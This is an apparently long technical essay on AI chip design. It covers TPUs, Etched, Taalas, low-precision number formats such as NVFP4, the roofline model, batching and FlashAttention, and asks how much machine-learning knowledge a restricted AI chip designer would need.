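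Google announced TPU v2 in May 2017, a month before its researchers published the transformer. TPU v3 was largely the same design with more matrix units and memory, and by April 2019 transformers accounted for 21% of its work. Although the designers had not foreseen attention, they had built the chip mainly for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a transformer's computation.

Google did specialise where it took little chip area and power. Recommendation models begin by looking up entries in very large tables, for example one row of 100 numbers for each of 80,000 words. Each lookup reads a few scattered rows and does little arithmetic, so a matrix unit doesn't help. Since TPU v2, Google has included a separate circuit for these lookups, the SparseCore. In TPU v4 it speeds up these models five- to sevenfold and takes up 5% of the chip's area and power. If the models had gone out of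 use, Google would have wasted that 5% but still had a useful chip. Designers could have got the idea for the SparseCore from a workload profile alone, because scattered reads show up in measurements of memory traffic.

Flexibility also had unplanned benefits. Google connected TPU v4 chips through optical switches, originally so that a large job could route around failed machines. The switches also let users rearrange the connections to suit a particular job, which significantly shortened the training of large language models, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

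In the talk *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, Patterson (2021) describes what Google had learnt by the time it deployed this inference chip in 2020. Several of the lessons are ordinary engineering. The components of a chip improve at different rates, the cost of owning a machine matters more than its purchase price, and compatibility with the existing compiler matters more than compatibility with old compiled programs. Other lessons concern the workload. Networks grow quickly, research advances change what the chips run, and some inference tasks need floating-point numbers. Jouppi reports that image models grew about tenfold in four years, and more recent models about tenfold every year. He recommends installing more memory than current models need, because this raises the initial cost but keeps the chip useful for much longer.

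Another lesson is that a network should behave the same on a new inference chip as on the chip it was trained on. Jouppi recalls that subtle rounding problems once delayed the release of a Google model by months. He also quotes a colleague, Luiz Barroso, who wanted to train models overnight and deploy them the next day without involving anyone with machine learning experience. Google's designers were using their knowledge of machine learning to reduce how much of it the people running the chips would need.

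The gain from designing a chip for neural networks shrank once GPUs had matrix units too. Jouppi says the first TPU delivered more than ten times the performance of contemporary chips for the same total cost. TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times faster than NVIDIA's A100, a GPU with matrix instructions, in systems of similar size.

### Etched's chip for transformers

Etched, a start-up founded in 2022, took the opposite view from Jouppi. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Sohu could not run recommendation models, convolutional networks or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. Etched wrote that its chips would be "useless" if another design replaced transformers. By Google's figures, such a chip could have handled 28% of Google's inference work on TPU v4 Lite in February 2020, and none of the work listed for TPU v1 in 2016.

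Etched had two reasons for the bet. One was that leading models had barely changed in structure between GPT-2 in 2019 and Llama 3 in 2024. The other was that matrix arithmetic uses a small share of a GPU's transistors. NVIDIA's H100 has about 270,000 multiply-add circuits in its matrix units, and at 10,000 transistors each they account for 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. Etched said most of the remaining area went to making the chip programmable, and proposed to fill it with arithmetic circuits instead. It claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens per second on a 70-billion-weight Llama model and replace 160 H100s.

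The possible saving is smaller than the transistor count suggests, because the other 96.7% includes memory and the circuits that move data, which a transformer also needs. Dally's estimate that instruction overhead uses about 11% of the energy in current GPUs also suggests that programmability adds much less overhead than Etched implied.

Etched also forecast how people would use transformers, assuming prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. With that mix, the limit on speed is arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. Reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before answering, shift the work towards decoding, where memory bandwidth matters most. A company can therefore be right that transformers will last and still choose the wrong balance of arithmetic and memory.

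The product Etched now sells is different. Its two main features, according to Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), are arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage and a pool of memory that many chips share, intended for fast decoding. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Etched, Raghuram and Wang state in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI* (2026) that the product is "not a transformer-only machine", and they list state-space models among the workloads it serves. In 2024 Etched had said that its chips would be useless if such models replaced transformers.

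Etched (2026) announced in August that its systems were already running non-transformer designs. It said it had delivered its first rack in July to Jane Street, a trading firm, which was "pleased with the early results". The only performance figure Etched gives is that very large models can run at over 80% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. It gives no figure in tokens per second, so this can't be compared directly with the earlier claims for Sohu.

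Etched's low-voltage circuits are closer to a general improvement than to a specialisation for transformers. The energy needed to switch a transistor falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to about a quarter, whatever the chip is calculating. Etched tuned the rest of the system by running terabytes of production traffic patterns through a simulator, and those patterns are a large-scale workload profile. A domain-restricted AI could work on either the circuits or the tuning, but in 2022 it would have had much more difficulty judging whether transformers would still dominate when the chip was ready.

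### Taalas's chips for a single model

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, makes chips that are much more specialised than Sohu would have been. Each chip runs one trained model, with the weights built into the circuit. The first, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Taalas made the chip in a 6-nanometre process, with 53 billion transistors. Its area of 815 square millimetres is close to the largest that manufacturers can print in one piece.

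Taalas stores the weights in read-only memory that is fixed when the chip is made. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it, but he did not explain how. Rewritable memory on the same chip holds the KV cache and small adjustments to the model, so customers can still fine-tune it to some extent.

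Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. He says it is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternatives, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. Taalas measured its own chip and NVIDIA's B200, and took the figures for Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The comparison somewhat favours Taalas because it measures speed per user. GPUs gain efficiency by serving many users together, which makes them slower for each user.

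These gains are far larger than the 10–20% that Jouppi was willing to give up, mainly because Taalas removes the need to read the weights from memory, while a hardwired convolution unit would have saved some arithmetic and control. At half a byte per weight, an ordinary chip would have to read about 68,000 gigabytes per second to generate 17,000 tokens per second for one user, which is about eight times the memory bandwidth of Google's TPU 8i.

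A new model requires a new chip, but Taalas changes only two layers of metal wiring out of more than a hundred. It says it can turn a model it has never seen into working hardware in two months. The low cost also makes a chip's short life easier to accept. If a chip costs a twentieth as much as a conventional one, a customer could buy a new one every year for six years and spend only 30% of the price of one conventional chip.

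### Whether hardwiring takes understanding

Most of the work of putting a given model into silicon seems to be translation. The weights and the list of operations are a complete operation specification. Software can convert them into wiring without any account of why the model works, much as a compiler converts a program. A domain-restricted AI could write that software, or design the blank chip that receives the weights. It would not need to see the weights for either task, and its developers would probably prefer that it didn't, since a file of weights and instructions for using them is a working AI model.

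Rounding the weights is one of two parts of the job that still require more knowledge of machine learning. HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic acknowledges that its answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Someone had to choose that mixture and decide that the loss was acceptable. Taalas's second generation, HC2, uses standard 4-bit formats, so the company can rely more on what others have learnt about how models behave at that precision.

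The other is choosing a model worth building into a chip. Taalas picked Llama 3.1 8B because it was small and openly available, and Bajic admits it isn't a leading-edge model. A customer could make this choice for the designer. Paresh Kharya, a Taalas vice president, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as having Taalas build chips for it in reasonable volume, so a company that has already paid for the training takes a fairly small additional risk.

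Taalas has not yet shown with HC2 that the method works for the largest models. It planned to deploy HC2 in the winter of 2026, with up to 20 billion weights per chip, so a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, would need at least 34 chips. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD agreed to buy the company in August. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) adds that AMD wants the chips to work alongside its GPUs. Customers could then move a model they no longer plan to change onto hardwired chips and keep the GPUs for everything else.

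### Dally's case for programmable chips

Dally argues against hardwiring even a single step such as attention. In his lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he says that a chip with too much hardwired could not have kept up with advances like those in DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. A chip built around earlier language models might have handled two of its features badly. The model was a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of its many parts, and it used a new form of attention that first compresses the data into a smaller space.

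DeepSeek-V3 is still a transformer, so a designer who correctly forecast that transformers would last could still have built the wrong chip. Knowing the research literature would have helped only partly. Dally says Google had used mixtures of experts for eight or ten years, but they had not been common in very large language models. He expects more such surprises, because much of the progress in efficiency comes from better models. An older example is GoogLeNet, an image network that beat its rival VGG with about a tenth of the operations.

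Every chip is specialised to some extent, because its designers have to decide how much arithmetic, on-chip memory bandwidth and external memory bandwidth to provide, and any choice will suit some programs better than others. Dally does not dispute this, but he objects to restrictions that bring no benefit, such as a unit that can multiply only matrices with a dimension of 8.

NVIDIA sells programmable chips, so Dally's view matches his employer's interest, though the company has also hedged. CBINEWS reports that NVIDIA licensed Groq's inference technology for a reported $20 billion in December 2025 and presented a Groq language processor the following March. Part of Dally's objection also doesn't apply to Taalas's approach, because a company that can make a new chip in two months doesn't have to predict models years ahead, provided the new model's operations fit the existing base design.

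Dally's argument makes ignorance of machine learning less of a handicap for a chip designer. If experts at NVIDIA cannot predict the next model, they have to build a chip that can run whatever model comes next, and a domain-restricted AI could aim to do the same. It would still need to know how much memory bandwidth to provide for each unit of arithmetic. It could measure that ratio on today's programs, but someone else would have to tell it when people were about to use their models differently, as they did with reasoning models.

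## Low-precision number formats: what a chip designer cannot read off the program

Google, NVIDIA and Taalas disagree about how much of a model to fix in hardware, but all three build chips for low-precision numbers. By Dally's count, lower-precision formats account for 32x of NVIDIA's 5,000-fold gain, more than any other factor. A designer usually can't tell from the program a chip will run how low the precision can go before the model gets worse.

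### Why fewer bits save so much

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the rough size, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. Multiplying the mantissas takes much more work, which grows with the square of the mantissa's width. WikiChip, an online reference on processors, uses this square to compare the first three formats in the table, including in the width a leading 1 that the formats don't store. The last two rows extend the same calculation.

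| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 24² = 576 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 11² = 121 |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 8² = 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 4² = 16 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 2² = 4 |

By this count, an FP4 multiplier does 1/144 as much work as an FP32 one. The saving for a whole chip is smaller, partly because the matrix units still add the products in 32 bits.

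### How bfloat16 began in software

Before Google had a training chip, it trained networks on ordinary processors and GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. Jouppi recalls that its software saved storage space by keeping only the first 16 bits of each number, so pi became 3.140625. This format keeps all eight exponent bits but only seven of the 23 mantissa bits, so it loses precision but can still represent very large and very small numbers. Google's programmers called it BF16, after the Google Brain research group. The standard 16-bit format, FP16, has more mantissa bits but too narrow a range for this purpose.

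The designers of TPU v2 realised that they could build multipliers for these 16-bit inputs, add the products in 32 bits, and get the same results as the existing software. The multipliers would be about an eighth the size of 32-bit ones, according to Wang and Kanwar (2019) in *BFloat16*.

A designer who knew nothing about neural networks could have seen that Google's code dropped half of every stored number, and concluded that the multipliers didn't need that half. But the code dropped it only because people who trained networks had tried the truncation and found that their models still worked. Wang and Kanwar attribute the choice of format to years of experience with many kinds of network, which had shown that the size of the exponent matters far more than the size of the mantissa.

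Google's engineers were less certain that 8 bits would be enough. The first TPU ran networks in 8-bit integers because researchers had shown in 2011 that inference did not need 32-bit floating point. The team also supported 16-bit integers through software, which Chao and Saeta call "insurance", and mostly recurrent networks used them. Training in 8 bits came later, with the FP8 floating-point formats, and was common by 2025.

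### NVFP4 and its shared scales

Four bits give only sixteen codes. In FP4 they represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Almost no values in a neural network fall naturally on these numbers, so the chip stores a scale alongside the codes and multiplies by it when it uses them.

NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 neighbouring values its own 8-bit scale. A block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value. The scale is the largest absolute value in the block divided by 6, so that this value maps to 6, the largest magnitude a 4-bit code can represent.

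A small example with blocks of four shows why the scales help. In the table, the first four numbers form one block and the last four another. A single scale for all eight numbers must cover values up to 12, so it is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. With one scale per block, the first block's scale is 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1 and the second's is still 2.

| Original value | Rounded with one scale | Error | Rounded with a scale per block | Error |
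|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| −6.6 | −6.0 | 0.60 | −6.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.88** | | **0.97** |

The whole improvement comes from the block of small numbers, where the total error falls from 0.98 to 0.07. When the blocks share one scale, a single large number in another block makes the scale so coarse that three of the four small values round to zero.

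The 8-bit block scales need rounding too. Before rounding, NVFP4 uses a 32-bit scale for the whole array to stretch the block scales until the largest equals 448, the top of the FP8 range. Here that multiplies them by 224. The scale of 2 becomes exactly 448, but 0.1 becomes 22.4, which rounds to 22 in FP8. The small block's effective scale is therefore about 0.098, which raises its total error to 0.08.

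Smaller blocks let each scale fit its values more closely, but they need more scales. Blocks of 8 would take 5 bits per value, and blocks of 32 would take 4.25. A designer can measure the hardware overhead of these scales without any model. On an NVIDIA test chip, supporting such scales added 0.8% to energy use, according to Dally's slides. The benefit, however, depends on how the values are distributed and how rounding affects the finished model.

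### Clipping

A designer can choose a scale too small to reach the largest value in a block and store extreme values as the top code, which is called clipping. This makes a few values badly wrong but rounds all the others more finely.

In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally considers weights that range from −0.8 to 0.8 but mostly lie near zero. Sixteen evenly spaced levels over the full range are about 0.107 apart. Clipping the range to −0.2 to 0.2 reduces the spacing to 0.027 and shrinks rounding errors fourfold, but it turns a weight of 0.8 into 0.2. Clipping gives a lower average squared error as long as fewer than about one weight in 400 is at 0.8 and the rest lie inside the narrower range. Dally says that with the best clipping point, four bits are almost as accurate as six on typical network weights.

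A designer could use a histogram of the values, which a workload profile could easily include, to find the clipping point that minimises squared error. But the histogram doesn't show whether squared error is the right thing to minimise. NVIDIA's method for training models in NVFP4 scales each block to its largest value instead of clipping in this way.

### Structured sparsity

Setting some weights to zero is another way to approximate a model. In 2:4 structured sparsity, at most two of every four consecutive weights may be nonzero. The weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05 become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The chip stores 0.9 and 0.4 with a two-bit position for each, uses the positions to select the first and third of the four inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four. The fixed pattern keeps the circuit regular. Dally spent four or five years looking for a practical way to exploit irregular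 zeros before settling on the fixed pattern. *SpenseGPT* notes that AMD and Meta have since adopted it in their chips.

The damage depends on the weights. The two that the chip drops carry 1.3% of the sum of squares in this group, but would carry 38% in a group such as 0.5, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.3. Qin points out that extra bits for the remaining weights can't repair this loss, whereas each extra bit halves an ordinary rounding error. Storing the positions of the remaining weights also takes memory, so 2:4 sparsity with 8-bit values needs as much memory as storing all the weights as 5-bit numbers.

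2:4 sparsity, which drops two weights in every four, may make a language model much less accurate. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that it cut the average accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B to 15.3%, while a milder pattern that drops two weights in every eight kept it at 51.6%, close to the original. Retraining lets the remaining weights make up for the lost ones.

Qin's retraining runs show how easily a tester can be misled. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, recovered within 250 million tokens. But the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, stayed far below that of a similar sparse model whose makers had retrained it thirteen times longer on different data. In Qin's fifteen closest comparisons between sparsity and lower precision, the method with the smaller numerical error did better on tests of the whole model only slightly more than half the time. A designer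 who can measure numerical error but not model quality would often choose wrongly in such cases.

### What it took to train in four bits

The best evidence on error tolerance comes from training, where rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, once in 4-bit NVFP4 and once in 8-bit FP8. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding, a gap NVIDIA thinks may be noise. The 4-bit model's loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and a little over 1.5% higher at the end.

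A program written for 32-bit numbers gives no hint that this would work. With ordinary rounding throughout it would not have, and NVIDIA had to change the training method in four ways:

- **Layers in higher precision.** About 15% of the linear layers, mostly the last ones, stay in 16 bits. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss grew instead of falling.
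- **Random rounding of gradients.** Gradients are the numbers that say how each weight should change. A gradient of 0.1 lies between the codes 0 and 0.5, and rounding to the nearest always gives 0, so the weight would never move. NVIDIA rounds it up to 0.5 one time in five, which is right on average. The same trick makes the forward pass worse.
- **Spreading out extreme values.** A Hadamard transform mixes neighbouring numbers, so that 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, which is easier to store in four bits. Applied to both sides of a matrix product, the transforms cancel out.
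- **Square blocks for weights.** The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction. Scales for blocks of 16 by 16 ensure that both passes use the same rounded weights.

Removing any one of these made the 12-billion-weight model train worse. Smaller models on shorter runs may not need them all.

Error tolerance therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, so one measurement of a workload cannot establish it. A chip designer who switched the whole program to four bits would have seen training fail and reported that networks need eight. Finding that four bits could work required people who could change how the model learns, which makes studying error tolerance close to redesigning the model.

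Even the choice between two similar 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, required long training runs. An 8-billion-weight model needed 36% more training tokens in MXFP4 to reach the loss it had reached in NVFP4. Judged only by size and speed, MXFP4 is slightly better, because it takes 4.25 bits per value instead of 4.5 and NVIDIA's chips run both formats at the same speed. MXFP4 is an industry standard that uses blocks of 32 values and scales that are powers of two.

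### Larger models and longer runs

NVIDIA has since used the method on a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much the 4-bit format affected the loss, the engineers copied the model at three points in training, trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits, and compared the losses with those of the 4-bit run. The 4-bit losses were less than 0.4% higher on average. This evidence is indirect, since all three copies had already been trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, but a full second run in 16 bits would have been very expensive.

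The average can hide differences between tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of finished models. For one model, both versions solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. With 4 bits, the score fell from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, and rose from 17.2% to 19.1% on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Numerical analysis cannot determine whether the loss on Terminal-Bench is acceptable, because that depends on what customers do with the model.

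Different steps of training also tolerate different errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, from November 2026, explains that the forward pass needs small errors, while the backward pass tolerates larger ones if they aren't biased in one direction. The company used NVFP4 for part of the forward pass of its model Inkling 2 Small and an 8-bit format for the backward pass. NVIDIA's GB300 runs NVFP4 three times as fast as that 8-bit format, yet pretraining became only 8% faster than with 8 bits throughout. Reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, became 20% faster. A designer who judged by peak speed alone would greatly overestimate the format's value for this kind of training.

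### Finding the tolerance by trial

A designer might not need to understand any of this if they could test their ideas. The customer could supply a test harness, a program that accepts a choice of number format for each operation, runs the job and returns a score. By trying many combinations, the designer might discover that operations near the end of the chain need more bits, without knowing that these are the last layers of a neural network. Random rounding and Hadamard transforms are general mathematical tools, so a domain-restricted AI that knew numerical analysis could think of them. NVIDIA's engineers say that finding the best 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra took repeated attempts.

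But the trials have to be long. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on models of 8 and 30 billion weights. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. With every layer in four bits, even their best method failed on the 8-billion-weight model, but only after 300 billion tokens. They conclude that short tests can catch a catastrophic failure but can't show whether a method will preserve accuracy at full scale.

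Training that model on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations, at six operations per weight per token. A single GB300 would need eleven days at its peak 4-bit speed, and in practice several times longer. An AI company could afford hundreds of such trials, though not at the scale of Nemotron 3 Ultra. A designer who knows no machine learning could therefore carry out this kind of search if someone else builds the harness, pays for the computing and chooses a score that reflects what users care about. Qin's result with perplexity suggests that choosing the score requires real knowledge of language models. The designer might also infer from the harness that the program is learning, since the score improves slowly over billions of steps.

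Researchers spent years finding out that blocks of 16 four-bit numbers with 8-bit scales are good enough, but the result fits in one line of a designer's brief. Anyone can now write that line because NVIDIA has published both the format and the training method. The exception is formats that nobody has tried at scale. Dally says numbers can go "quite a bit less than four bits", but he expects the next steps to be harder than the move from 32 bits to 16.

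### Error tolerance outside AI

Applications other than neural networks also tolerate error. Screens commonly show each colour in 8 bits because people hardly notice finer steps, and music compression discards sounds that listeners can't hear. Approximate computing is a field of engineering that accepts small errors to save energy. A designer who knew these subjects would know to ask how many bits a new application needs, even if they had never heard of machine learning. But the answer varies. Dally says graphics needed 32-bit arithmetic, although the final colours use far fewer bits.

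Scientists increasingly state in advance how much error they can tolerate. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as using the least time and energy that still meets a "trust target", such as a maximum error in the quantity of interest. Such a target can be written into a brief. It is easier to set for a simulation, where the error in a bridge's predicted load has a clear meaning, than for a language model, whose quality can be judged only across many different tasks.

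### The Ozaki scheme

Low-precision circuits can also produce high-precision results. The Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, splits each 64-bit number into short slices, multiplies the slices on low-precision units and adds up the results. Long multiplication works the same way. A calculator that could multiply only two-digit numbers could still find 1234 × 5678 by splitting them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

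- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts ten thousands
- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, which counts hundreds
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The total is 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, with no rounding. The scheme likewise chooses slices short enough that every product can be computed without rounding.

With two slices per number, the original scheme needed four multiplications, and that count grows with the square of the number of slices. A later version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders after division instead of slices and needs fewer multiplications. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) reports that one configuration needs 37 FP8 matrix multiplications for each 64-bit one. That configuration can therefore save time only on chips where FP8 is more than 37 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, a gap that AI has helped to widen. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach to 4-bit units. Agullo and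 colleagues note that the results don't match true 64-bit arithmetic bit for bit, that the range of numbers can be narrower, and that it is unclear how well the approach will work for operations such as division and square roots.

These methods make a feature built for AI useful more generally. A domain-restricted AI asked to speed up climate models could sensibly recommend a chip full of small multipliers, which AI companies would also want to buy. Its multipliers would probably differ somewhat from those in a chip designed for AI, though. The original Ozaki scheme works best with 8-bit integers, because they allow fewer and wider slices than FP8, and scientists still make little use of formats with shared block scales. NVIDIA, however, has reduced 8-bit integer performance in its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips, which is partly why Uchino and Ozaki (2026) developed the FP8 method in *Double-Precision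 Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*.

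## Attention and memory bandwidth in language models

Storing numbers in fewer bits helps a chip even when its multipliers are idle, because the numbers take less time to fetch from memory. When a language model writes an answer, fetching data takes nearly all the time. To reduce that time, some engineers rearranged the calculation so that the chip moves less data and gets the same result. Others changed the model, and then had to test whether it still worked as well.

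### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes the prompt in a phase called prefill, then generates its answer in a phase called decoding. During prefill, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. During decoding for a single user, the chip has to read every weight in the model to produce each token, and it uses each weight in only one multiplication.

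The roofline model shows which resource limits each phase. It combines the chip's peak arithmetic speed P, in operations per second, and its memory bandwidth W, in bytes per second, with the program's arithmetic intensity, I = operations ÷ bytes moved:

Highest possible speed = the smaller of P and W × I

On a graph, the limit rises with I and then goes flat, like a roof, at I = P ÷ W, which Berkeley Lab calls the machine balance. Memory bandwidth limits a program when I is below this value, and arithmetic speed limits it when I is above.

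Dally's 2024 slides list NVIDIA's B200 with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 10 petaflops (10¹⁶ operations per second) in FP8. Wccftech gives half that speed without sparsity, so P is 5 × 10¹⁵, W is 8 × 10¹², and the machine balance is 625 operations per byte. Suppose the chip runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, for one user. To write one token, it has to:

- read 70 gigabytes of weights, which takes 8.75 milliseconds
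- do 140 billion operations, which takes 0.028 milliseconds

The model performs 2 operations for each byte read from memory, while the accelerator can perform 625 in the time it takes to read that byte. The multipliers are therefore busy only about 0.3% of the time. The user gets at most 114 tokens per second.

In prefill, a prompt of 4,000 tokens raises the intensity to about 8,000, so arithmetic limits the speed. The chip could process the prompt in 0.11 seconds, while generating an answer of the same length would take 35 seconds. *FengHuang* (2025) reports a similar contrast for the Qwen3 language model, which needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decoding as in prefill.

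### Batching and the KV cache

A company can use the idle multipliers by serving many users together, which engineers call batching. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from each user. If weights were the only data it had to read, the B200 would reach its machine balance with about 313 users.

Each user needs a separate KV cache. In ordinary attention, each cached number is used in one multiplication and one addition per new token. If each number is stored in two bytes, the chip does about one operation per byte it reads, regardless of the number of users. Patel and Singh point out that memory bandwidth therefore limits attention during decoding at any batch size.

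The caches are large. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens would fill 2.6 gigabytes. The table applies the per-token figure to the 70-billion-weight model on a B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory. The speeds are upper limits, and the last column leaves out the arithmetic for attention.

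| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 110 | 110 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 96 GB | 83 | 832 | 2.3% |
| 46 | 191 GB | 42 | 1,931 | 5.4% |

Serving 46 users fills the memory. The chip then produces about 18 times as many tokens as it does for one user, but each user waits more than twice as long, and the multipliers are still idle most of the time.

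### What a profile would show

Someone with no knowledge of language models could find this bottleneck by measuring the program. Berkeley Lab teaches the roofline model to people who write scientific software. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* automatically places a running program on a roofline graph and shows whether memory or arithmetic limits its performance.

A domain-restricted AI with such a profile would see that the program reads the same 70 gigabytes about a hundred times a second and never changes them. It would also see that a second block of data grows by a fixed amount at each step, and that the program then rereads the whole block. It could therefore recommend more bandwidth, more memory, and handling several streams of work together. It might even propose different chips for the two phases, as *SPAD* (2025) does, because the two phases' measurements differ so much.

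The profile depends on how people are using the model at the time, though. In *SPAD*'s simulations, prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when prompts are very short (around 64 tokens) or very long, and decoding becomes more sensitive to arithmetic when batches are large. A designer working from a profile of a service with short chats could choose the wrong balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth for one that processes whole books.

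A profile also can't show how long users are willing to wait. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally says that NVIDIA's current systems reach about 250 tokens per second per user, and that the company hopes for 2,500 to 5,000. For the model in the example, 2,500 tokens per second would require 175 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about as much as 22 B200s combined. The chips would also have to exchange results very quickly between steps. NVIDIA wants this speed partly because reasoning models and AI agents generate a lot of text before the user sees anything. The target therefore depends partly on a forecast of how people will use AI, which someone would have to put in the brief.

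### FlashAttention

During prefill and training, attention creates a memory problem of its own. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. The query describes what the token is looking for, the key is what other tokens match against, and the value is the information they receive. If Q, K and V are the tables of all queries, keys and values, attention computes:

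- S = QKᵀ ÷ √d, a score for every pair of tokens
- P = softmax(S), which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1
- O = PV, the weighted average of the values

For 8,192 tokens, the attention score matrix S has 67 million entries. A simple program writes them to the chip's external memory, reads them back for the softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads those back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this by working on small tiles that fit in on-chip memory. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention ran two to three times as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library.

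Softmax seems to need a whole row of scores at once, because it raises a fixed number to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Programs also subtract the row's largest score first to keep the powers from overflowing. FlashAttention avoids needing the whole row at once by keeping running totals and correcting them whenever it finds a larger score.

Take one token that attends to four others, with scores 1, 3, 2 and 4 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40. Powers of 2 keep the arithmetic simple. Computed all at once, the weights are 2, 8, 4 and 16, and the output is (20 + 160 + 120 + 640) ÷ 30 = 31.3. Computed in two tiles, it goes like this:

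| Step | Largest score so far | Sum of weights | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tile (scores 1 and 3) | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 |
| Halve the old totals, because the largest score rose by 1 | 4 | 0.625 | 11.25 |
| Add the second tile (scores 2 and 4) | 4 | 0.625 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.875 | 11.25 + 7.5 + 40 = 58.75 |

Dividing 58.75 by 1.875 gives 31.3 again. The chip never had to store the full row.

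This method uses the formula for attention, the sizes of the chip's memories, and the rule that 2^(a+b) = 2^a × 2^b. It does not depend on what the tokens are, so a domain-restricted AI could discover it from a specification of the operation. The AI could also check its work by running the old and new programs on random numbers and comparing the outputs. AI agents have already designed an attention chip from a written brief.

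The outputs would differ slightly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The difference matters to some users. In the training version of FlashAttention-4, the order of some additions can vary from run to run. *FlashAttention-4*, a post on Tri Dao's blog, describes an optional mode that fixes the order and keeps up to 85–90% of the speed.

### When exponentials became the bottleneck

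As matrix units got faster, computing the exponentials that softmax needs eventually became another limit. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of NVIDIA's B200 with those of its predecessor, the H100. Each processing block on the B200 does 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as on the H100, but still only 16 exponentials.

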